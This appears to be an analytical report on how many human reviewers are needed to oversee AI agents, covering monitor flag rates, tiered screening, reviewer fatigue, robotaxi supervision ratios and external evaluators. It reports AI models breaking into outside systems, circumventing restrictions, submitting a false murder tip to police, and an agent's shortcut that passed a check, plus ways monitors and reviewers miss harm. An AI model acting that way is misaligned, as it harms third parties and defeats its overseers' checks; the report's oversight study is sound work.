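Suppose a company runs 100,000 sessions a day (all the numbers in this example are invented). Its monitor flags 0.5% of them, or 500, and its reviewers pick another 0.1%, or 100, at random. At 20 minutes each, the 600 reviews take 200 hours. If each reviewer manages five productive hours a day, the company needs 40 reviewers on duty. With a relief factor of 1.5, it has to employ 60.

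Sunnyside had a relief factor of 1.5 in 1913, and that is also realistic for a modern office that opens every day of the year. Someone who works five days a week and takes five weeks off works 235 days a year, so the relief factor is 365 divided by 235, or about 1.55.

The formula multiplies its inputs, so an error in one of them changes the number of people needed by the same proportion. If a careful review takes an hour instead of 20 minutes, the company needs 180 people instead of 60.

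Growth in volume has the same effect unless something else gives way:

| | 100,000 sessions a day | 1,000,000, same time per review | 1,000,000, same staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews a day | 600 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Minutes per review | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Reviewers on duty | 40 | 400 | 40 |
| People on the payroll | 60 | 600 | 60 |

At ten times the volume, the company can hire another 540 people or cut each review to two minutes. In two minutes, a reviewer might see that an agent had deleted some files, but would hardly have time to work out whether anyone needed them.

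Reading every session, even at the original volume, would take more than 33,000 hours a day and a staff of 10,000. SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), an opinion piece by Emre Kazim, cites the same problem of scale to argue that AI systems should monitor other AI systems while people set the rules. Kazim co-founded an AI governance company, so he has something to gain from this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports him. He is less convincing when he dismisses sampled audits, because a random sample is the only part of the reviewers' work that the monitor did not choose.

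### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 90% of those. In the example, ten of the day's sessions are harmful and the monitor flags nine of them. It flags 500 sessions in all, so the other 491 are false alarms.

The monitor correctly ignores 99.5% of harmless sessions, but there are 99,990 of those and only ten harmful ones. The remaining 0.5% produces about 500 false flags, so fewer than 2% of all flags are real. Each of the 40 reviewers checks about 12 flagged sessions a day and sees a real case about once every four or five days.

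Some kinds of harm may be much rarer than this. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarizes the safety document for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. According to this summary, Anthropic's own monitoring found the model circumventing a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 responses, and transferring data without authorization in fewer than one in 500,000. The rates per session could be a good deal higher, because a session can contain many responses. The reported rates also include only what the monitoring caught.

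If one session in 500,000 were harmful, the 40 reviewers in the example would together see one real case among nearly 2,800 flags every five or six days. Reviewer fatigue would be a serious concern, since almost every session they opened would be harmless.

A company can cut false alarms by making its monitor less sensitive, but the monitor will then miss more real problems. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), a talk on how OpenAI reviews code, described the same tradeoff. An AI model that reports every possible problem finds more of the real ones, but it also reports many that are not real. If it reports only the most serious bugs, it is right more often but overlooks more.

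Trębacz suggested that a comment on code is worth making if the damage it prevents outweighs the effort of checking it and the damage it could do if it is wrong. The company in the example spends about 18.5 hours checking flags for each real case it finds. That time is well spent if the agent was about to delete a customer database, but probably not if it was about to send a rude email.

Random sampling finds very few rare cases. In the example, the monitor misses one harmful session a day, and reviewers who sampled one session in 1,000 would find one of these about every 1,000 days. Sampling is more useful for checking the monitor. Reviewers would look at 36,500 random sessions in a year. If the monitor were catching nothing, they could expect to find three or four harmful sessions among them, whereas with a monitor that catches 90% they would probably find none. The company would therefore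 need about a year to tell a good monitor from a useless one, assuming that its reviewers recognize harm.

### What developers have reported

The best public figures for the formula come from OpenAI, which uses an AI model to monitor its own employees' coding agents. AINews reports that in roughly five months the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions and passed about 1,000 conversations to people. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the system reviewed more than 130,000 sessions a day, and at most one in 20,000 reached a person. That rate, 0.005%, is a hundredth of the flag rate in the example.

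About seven conversations a day reached OpenAI's reviewers. At 20 minutes each, they would take a little over two hours, less than half of one reviewer's five productive hours a day. Even if each conversation took all five hours, OpenAI would need only seven reviewers on duty and about ten on the payroll.

With so few flags, staffing depends more on the hours when someone has to be available than on the amount of review work. LLMBase reports that the monitor checks each session within 30 minutes of its end and that two OpenAI teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response, investigate possible problems. Keeping one reviewer available around the clock takes more than four employees, even if they spend most of their shifts waiting.

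The low flag rate is good news only if the monitor caught nearly everything serious. According to LLMBase, the monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, and others they had not. This test is useful, but it cannot count sessions that both missed. None of the 1,000 conversations reached the highest level of severity, and many came from employees who were deliberately testing the system, so fewer of them were real problems.

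Review time is harder to estimate. Trębacz recalled that several times she thought the AI reviewer's comment on her code was wrong, and found out only after an hour's work that it was right. Her memory of some difficult cases doesn't give an average, but she was checking a single comment on code she had written herself. She said that even the very experienced engineers OpenAI had hired to judge such comments found it hard when the code was not their own.

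A long session could take much longer to review. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. A reviewer who spent 20 minutes on one would have to cover at least half an hour of the agent's work every minute.

| Input | Invented example | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions a day | 100,000 | more than 130,000 for OpenAI's internal coding agents |
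| Share of sessions passed to people | 0.5% | at most 0.005% at OpenAI |
| Harmful sessions | 1 in 10,000 | fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses for circumventing restrictions, at Anthropic |
| Time per review | 20 minutes | an hour for one comment, in an anecdote from OpenAI |
| Sampling rate | 0.1% | — |
| Productive hours a day | 5 | — |
| Relief factor | 1.5 | — |

The last three rows remain assumptions. The best test of the whole calculation would use the number of people in OpenAI's two teams and the time they spend on each case.

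OpenAI's figures may be a poor guide for companies that use agents without building them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, consider a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. When the monitor flags a possible violation, a reviewer must decide whether the agent made a defensible judgment or discriminated against somebody, which takes knowledge of banking. The records are also scattered among several organizations that do not share them. A bank's reviewer might well spend most of the 20 minutes finding out what the agent looked at.

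### Tiered screening

A company can reduce the number of flags by using several monitors in sequence. A cheap monitor checks every session and passes on anything doubtful. A stronger, more expensive one checks only those sessions, and people review the ones it still flags.

This saves computing as well as labor. Anthropic used to run a full check on its models' output for policy violations, which added 23% to the cost of running the models. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the company cut the added cost to about 1% by giving everything a light check and reserving the expensive analysis for the small share that looked risky.

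The effect on reviewers can be just as large. Suppose the company in the example replaces its monitor with two tiers. The first passes 2% of sessions to the second, including 95% of the harmful ones. The second sends 5% of those to people, including 90% of the harmful ones.

| Per day | One monitor | Two tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions the second monitor examines | — | 2,000 |
| Sessions flagged to people | 500 | 100 |
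| Harmful sessions among the flags | 9 | about 8.5 |
| Harmful sessions missed | 1 | about 1.5 |
| Reviews, including 100 random ones | 600 | 200 |
| People on the payroll | 60 | 20 |

Adding a second monitor cuts the payroll by two-thirds and raises the share of flags that are real from one in 56 to about one in 12. But the company misses 50% more harmful sessions, because the second monitor never sees what the first one drops. The first monitor should therefore pass on far more sessions than it would if people had to read them all, since only the second monitor has to do so.

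Anthropic tried this on a much larger scale in 2026, after finding that its models had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests. To find out whether this had happened elsewhere, it searched 481 million records, many of them from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first scan for signs that a model had reached the internet selected 9.2 million records, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

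At 20 minutes per record, the 40 reviewers in the example would have taken 42 years to read all 9.2 million. People could not have done this alone, however many were hired, so the second tier was essential.

The episode also shows that the choice of which records to search can matter more than the monitors. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records from tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents. The fourth, from January 2026, was in records that search had missed, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. Extra reviewers working through the original 141,000 records would not have found it.

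Two monitors can also work side by side, so that either can flag a session. This catches more problems but raises more false alarms. Anthropic's later tests suggest the extra work can be worthwhile. One set of monitors that read records afterwards would have missed the incident that worried the company most, while its new live monitors reliably caught that kind of behavior.

A live monitor puts different demands on people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm therefore stops the task as well as taking up a reviewer's time, and the person who has to restart the task cannot leave it until after the weekend.

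Companies can also choose which sessions their reviewers check. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend heavier monitoring for riskier work, since an agent that summarizes meetings needs less than one that checks loan applications. They say engineering budgets currently determine what companies monitor. If a tenth of the example's sessions were high-risk, the company could take all 100 of its random reviews from those and sample them at ten times the rate without hiring anyone. It would then learn nothing about the other 90,000 sessions, so it would have to be sure it had sorted the sessions by risk correctly.

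### How fast the work is growing

Agents are doing more of the work that needs checking. Srikumar and Nguyen report that tools for taking action, such as editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Even if total tool use had stayed the same, agents would have used these about 2.4 times as often. A wrong payment does harm at once, without anyone having to act on it as they would on a wrong answer.

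The amount of code is also growing quickly, and not only for the developer who has tens of times as much to read. Trębacz said that OpenAI's AI reviewer now checks every proposed change to the company's internal code, and that human attention was not necessarily growing as fast as the code. She had already seen colleagues start relying on the AI reviewer's approval, which she called an imperfect guarantee.

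If a company's volume doubled every six months, it would grow tenfold in 20 months. The company in the example would then need 600 reviewers instead of 60, unless its flag and sampling rates fell to a tenth of what they were.

Better monitors could offset much of this growth. If one in 10,000 sessions were harmful, a million sessions a day would include 100 harmful ones. A perfect monitor would flag only those, and checking them at 20 minutes each would take about seven reviewers, not counting any random sampling. But the number of harmful sessions would still rise with volume, and a serious one would probably take far longer to check, because somebody would have to find out what the agent had damaged and tell the people affected.

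### The police tip that Anthropic found after 72 days

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, described cases in which Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, got at data that required a fee or an access token, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

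In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page did not contain a description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms.

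An Anthropic AI model submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder at 11:27 p.m. on Saturday, July 18. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). (Anthropic gives the date as October 8.) Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and that it had never reached them. The police called the delay "unacceptable". If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives might have wasted time on it, and Anthropic would have found out too late to stop them.

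A shortage of reviewers can cause delays. If the company in the example had 39 reviewers on duty instead of 40, it would fall 15 reviews further behind every day. After 72 days, 1,080 sessions would be waiting, almost two days' work for the whole team. If reviewers took the oldest session first, each newly flagged session would wait that long before anyone opened it.

But Fortune and Bot Mutiny do not say whether a monitor had screened this session in July, so more reviewers might not have helped. If a monitor had flagged the session and left it in a queue, more reviewers would have found it sooner. If a monitor had screened it and seen nothing wrong, Anthropic needed a better monitor. If no monitor covered these tests, Anthropic needed to extend its monitoring to them. A random sample would have been very unlikely to find the session, since a 0.1% sample has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including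 any particular one. The simplest remedy would have been to forbid the model to send forms.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This removes the danger without giving reviewers more work, but it would not suit a business whose agents have to use the web. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic built new tools that blocked every case in the report when the company tested them. This is encouraging, but the company already knew what those cases looked like, and future cases may be different.

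Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested unreleased models and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A company that tracked only its reviewers' workload could easily overlook such a decline. In the example, a monitor that caught 70% of harmful sessions instead of 90% would flag 498 sessions a day instead of 500. Reviewers would be almost as busy, but the monitor would miss three harmful sessions a day instead of one.

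## How much can one person oversee before review stops working?

Reviewers often fail to recognize a harmful session when they open one, though the staffing formula assumes they will. In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, people approving a coding agent's commands refused a plainly dangerous one only 13.6% of the time. A company could still miss most of the harm no matter how many reviewers like these it employed.

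Reviewers fail for at least four reasons. Their attention declines when they watch for something rare. They trust a machine's answer more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias. They approve frequent requests out of habit, and sometimes they don't know enough about the work to notice mistakes. A break can restore attention, but it doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the necessary knowledge of banking or biology. So a company has to find out why its reviewers miss things before it can decide how much work to give each of them.

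### Attention during a long watch

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of this problem in 1948. People watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and reported whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about one in six of these longer jumps in the first half hour and about one in four after that.

Researchers have found the same decline many times since. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call it one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although its cause is still disputed. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* reports declines even in sessions of only about 12 minutes, in which people did a driving task and a detection task at once.

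An observer may miss more signals because they have become worse at telling signals from the background, become more reluctant to report doubtful ones, or stopped looking. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that the share of signals detected cannot distinguish a loss of discrimination from a change in caution. A company might correct reluctance by telling its reviewers to report doubtful cases, but this would produce more false alarms and would not help a reviewer who could no longer tell signals from the background.

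People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search for tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Signals in the classic experiments came about 30 times an hour. In the invented company with 100,000 sessions a day, each reviewer meets a real case once every four or five days, so the laboratory results may understate the problem. But opening one session at a time and giving a verdict on it is more absorbing than watching a dial. Gaube and colleagues add that people monitor less well when cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems, and the records of AI agents often are.

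### Trusting the machine's answer

Automation bias can affect people who are fully alert. They either miss a problem because the machine did not flag it or follow the machine's advice despite contradictory evidence. The idea comes from aviation. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time, even though they had information in front of them that would have exposed the problem.

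Experience gives reviewers some protection against an AI's mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time and very experienced ones about 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 20% and about 46%.

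A reviewer who opens a session and sees the monitor's opinion at the top of the screen is in much the same position. A more accurate monitor might even make the review worse, because a reviewer who has seen it be right a hundred times has little reason to doubt it the next time. Passi and Singh likewise argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent.

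Light checking isn't always bias. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of how people check an AI system's work, found that participants matched their effort to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the system, which is often sensible. But they commonly judged only the visible result, and some did not notice at the time that they were checking less. A manager therefore can't find out whether reviewers are overloaded just by asking them.

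### Approving out of habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve because a coding agent keeps asking for permission. They may approve a request without reading it, so their approval is not a sign that the agent has persuaded them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which an outside company recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers (14%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

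The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop may be due to people who click quickly, since they reach the fiftieth request sooner. But 17% is already very low, and fatigue built up during the session can't explain it. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and many were probably already in the habit of approving requests. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was introducing a feature that replaces most of these requests with the automated check. People might do better on their own projects, but they would have to do much better to match the automated check.

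In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. Stronger evidence is that many people avoid the requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

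Experienced users approve fewer of an AI agent's actions one by one. According to Blockchain News's summary of an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in. That may well be a better use of their time, but the figures don't measure how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented.

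### Not knowing enough to judge

Passi and Singh did their fieldwork in a laboratory that tests how well AI agents handle ordinary biological research. They describe three kinds of oversight there: checking the agent's work afterwards, watching it live, and "steering", which means setting the agent's instructions and limits before it starts.

The team asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed. The team found the error only when they later examined how the agent had reached its answer. A reviewer who did not know why biologists measure every fly could have read the same record and missed the error.

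In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, looked first at a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. This check is quick, but it depends on knowing how flies walk, and it can miss small timing errors. One programming language numbers video frames from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by a frame. The program runs without an error and the plot still looks plausible.

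The team argued over how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. The agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but detailed ones made it more expensive to run and could "smuggle a solution" into the task, in which case the scientist had already done much of the thinking.

Even knowledgeable reviewers can also have too much to read. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, while answering a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them would take about half an hour, longer than the 20 minutes the invented company allows for a whole review.

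This fieldwork shows how errors go unnoticed, but not how often. The team were specialists who had designed the tasks, so people who know less about the subject would probably miss more errors.

Reviewers may also lose their knowledge. The World Economic Forum article asks how long a lawyer who only reviews contracts drafted by AI would still notice a missing clause. Mitchell and colleagues trace this worry to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation leaves operators least prepared just when they have to take over. If the same is true of AI oversight, a workload that a reviewer can manage this year may be too much for the same person in three years.

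### Forty-three cars to one assistant

Driverless taxis are one of the few businesses with a published supervision ratio. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each. Some vehicles are parked or charging, so the number of moving vehicles per assistant is lower. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 294 employees working 40 hours a week, or about one employee for every ten vehicles, before allowing for leave.

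Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, though they have since relaxed the rule.

Waymo's assistants answer requests from the cars rather than watching them. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, a car sends a request when its software encounters something ambiguous. An available assistant answers, usually within seconds, and then returns to a shared pool. Some requests are about whether the cabin is clean, and others are for a path around an obstacle. The software stays in control of the car, can reject the advice, and resolves most of its questions before anyone replies. A more senior team deals with collisions and the police.

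Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars request remote help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven companies it asked refused to say. Waymo's other figures are consistent with very different call rates. It provides about 400,000 rides a week, or 34 for each hour that an assistant is on duty. The assistant would spend 34 minutes of that hour on calls if every ride led to two 30-second calls, and 17 minutes if there were one five-minute call for every ten rides.

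An average also hides what happens when many cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request human confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), these requests spiked and created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. The company temporarily suspended service. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

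If an assistant covers 43 cars and each makes one 30-second call an hour, the calls take about 22 minutes. If every car calls once every five minutes instead, the assistant has more than four hours of work to do each hour. AI agents could produce a similar spike, since a faulty update to one model might affect thousands of sessions at once.

A person who answers a call for help can still give the wrong answer. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its lights flashing and stop arms out. An assistant in Michigan, prompted by the car's software to say whether this was a school bus with active signals, replied "No", and the car drove past without a crash, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

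Outsiders had already reported many similar incidents. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, opened its inquiry after a media report from Atlanta, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. Texas officials then counted at least 19 illegal passes in one school year before Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). These accounts do not establish whether each car had called for help. But if the software misreads a scene and does not flag any uncertainty, the car won't call for help, and the assistant won't know about the error whether they oversee three cars or 43.

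The ratio does not apply to most work by AI agents because it depends on the machine sending a request at the right moment and waiting safely for the answer. The agent that measured one fly sent no request, and neither did the model that submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police, so somebody had to look for those errors.

Even for cars, February's ratio of 43 per assistant on duty is already out of date. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts the fleet at about 4,000 in October 2026. At February's ratio, the planned 20,000 cars would need about 465 assistants on duty. Waymo expects its cars to need help less often, so it will probably employ far fewer.

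### Which remedies work

Breaks have the longest record of reducing the decline in vigilance. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that Mackworth reduced or eliminated the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced it.

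Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gives its remote assistants 12-hour shifts with breaks (Aurora, 2026), and Tesla's work shifts of about seven and a half hours. A shorter shift would probably leave people less tired, but someone watching a live feed may still need to change tasks after half an hour. If reviewers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of other work, each feed would need two people. The company would lose little if the other work also needed doing.

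Planted test cases make bad cases less rare and let the company measure how many its reviewers catch. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which targets made up between 2% and 36% of what people saw. When targets were more common, people detected more of them but also raised more false alarms. In the invented company, one planted session a day for each of the 40 reviewers on duty would add 40 reviews a day and require about three more people on duty. That is a small addition for what the company would learn, as long as the planted cases resemble real harm and reviewers can't spot them as fakes.

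A second reviewer is expensive and may add less than expected. If two people each caught 80% of harmful sessions and made unrelated mistakes, together they would catch 96%. But reviewers often miss the same things. Anthropic's figures show this for a person paired with an automated check:

| | Check blocked it | Check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
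| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that it missed. They refused six, which raised the number caught from 937 to 943. Some of the commands probably looked harmless to both. A second reviewer is more useful if they see different information from the first, or at least give a verdict before seeing the first one's. Hiding the monitor's opinion until the reviewer has recorded their own takes almost no effort, and Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system more readily when they see its decision before forming their own.

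Explanations have a disappointing record. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Passi and Singh warn that an agent's own account of its steps is often incomplete or wrong. Ryo's plot of the fly's legs was more useful because it showed him the data, which he could compare with what he knew about flies. This is promising, but nobody in the laboratory measured how many errors such plots catch.

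Some evidence supports asking people fewer and better questions. Users who approve 97% of single commands reject 39% of the plans that the same agent presents. They may reject a plan because they want something else, so this does not prove that they notice danger more often, but they are clearly reading the plans. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned to the two groups and an AI model graded the harm, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

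When software handles approvals, people can't stop the dangerous commands it misses, because they no longer see the requests. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the automated check is better than constant requests, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

None of these studies reports a measured effect of authority to stop work. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations name the people who can halt an agent, withdraw its passwords or demand that it repeat a task. This seems right, since reviewers need to be able to act on the errors they find, but such authority won't help them find errors. Authority over the amount of work may matter more. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its assistants are and will take cars out of service when the assistants have too much to do. A company could do the same with AI agents by starting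 fewer sessions whenever the review queue grows too long.

### Is any number of agents per person defensible?

No general figure is known for how many AI agents one person can oversee before review stops working. Regulators and companies have put the number of driverless cars per human overseer at anything from three to 43, and that is for one kind of machine doing one kind of job. AI agents do far more varied work, and they may give no sign when they have gone wrong.

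A company can defend a limit on reviews per person for a particular kind of review if it has tested that limit. It would plant known bad sessions, gradually increase the number of reviews per person, and stop before the share that reviewers caught fell below what it could accept. If reviewers catch about 80%, it takes roughly 250 planted cases to measure that share to within five percentage points. Forty reviewers, each given one planted case a day, would finish in about a week. The company would have to repeat the test after a major change to the agents, because a new model may make mistakes that are harder to see.

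People cannot review some work reliably, however little of it they are given. Anthropic's testers missed five out of six dangerous commands near the start of a session, so giving each person fewer requests would not have made them reliable. The company instead had software screen each command, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

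## Who oversees AI now, and can the cost be sustained?

Very few people outside the AI companies oversee the most advanced systems. In late 2026, METR had six people working inside Anthropic, and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had agreed to send six to OpenAI. The European Union's AI Office had 71 people in its two main enforcement units. The companies' own teams are probably much larger, but their sizes are mostly unpublished. No major law specifies how many reviewers a company needs. Most companies could afford human review at today's prices. But as the price of AI falls, human review will take up a growing share of the cost of each session unless the share of sessions that people review falls about as fast.

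### Teams inside the companies

Waymo publishes how many remote assistants it has on duty, but AI developers rarely publish similar figures. OpenAI does not seem to have said how many people are in the two teams that investigate what its monitor flags, so outsiders can't work out the ratio of reviewers to sessions.

Even less is known about companies that use agents but don't develop them. The closest comparison is analysts who respond to security alerts in corporate networks. Srikumar and Nguyen report that these analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% experience burnout. Srikumar and Nguyen also quote Google DeepMind's plan for monitoring its own agents, in which the company expects "increasingly costly measures". In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

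### Evaluators from outside

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman responded with a similar promise. Such evaluators check whether the company's own tests, monitoring and claims about risk are sound. They don't review flagged sessions, so they would be in addition to the 60 reviewers in the invented example.

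EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team works in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them.

Three weeks after Anthropic announced this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) judged how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore had METR's conclusions but could not check much of the evidence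 behind them.

OpenAI's "four embedded assessors" are the organizations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its six people will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. That is 24 person-months of work to cover training, testing and the models' use inside OpenAI.

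Transluce has only six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

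Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, made the same point in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise but is still welcome, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it.

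Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic can take back. The last objection is the hardest to answer, because a bank cannot remove its examiner, and hiring sixty evaluators instead of six would not give them that protection.

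A rapid increase might also be difficult. METR is on both companies' lists, which suggests that few organizations are qualified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, points out that evaluators need expertise in the particular system. They may also have to test the whole agent, including the software around the model, which is expensive. Apollo Research, which would benefit from larger budgets, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that these programs "may not amount to much" if evaluators get too little access, money or influence.

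### Public regulators

The EU's AI Office has more legal power than any of these evaluators. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

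Other counts differ, partly because they cover different groups of people:

| Count | People |
|---|---|
| Whole AI Office, December 2024 | about 85 |
| Whole AI Office, 2026 | more than 140 |
| AI safety unit, 2026 | 36, or "over 40" |
| Safety unit plus regulation and compliance unit, summer 2026 | 71 |
| Extra posts expected in those two units in 2027 | about 40 |

The first figure comes from *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200 people implementing the rules. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports the count of 140 and the higher one for the safety unit, both from Commissioner Henna Virkkunen's reply to the Parliament. The figure of more than 125 comes from an undated European Commission page. The last two rows come from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New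 AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

With the new posts, the two units would have about 111 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The two units have other work too, because the Office also supervises AI systems that a developer builds on its own model and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office has a panel of 60 independent experts to help.

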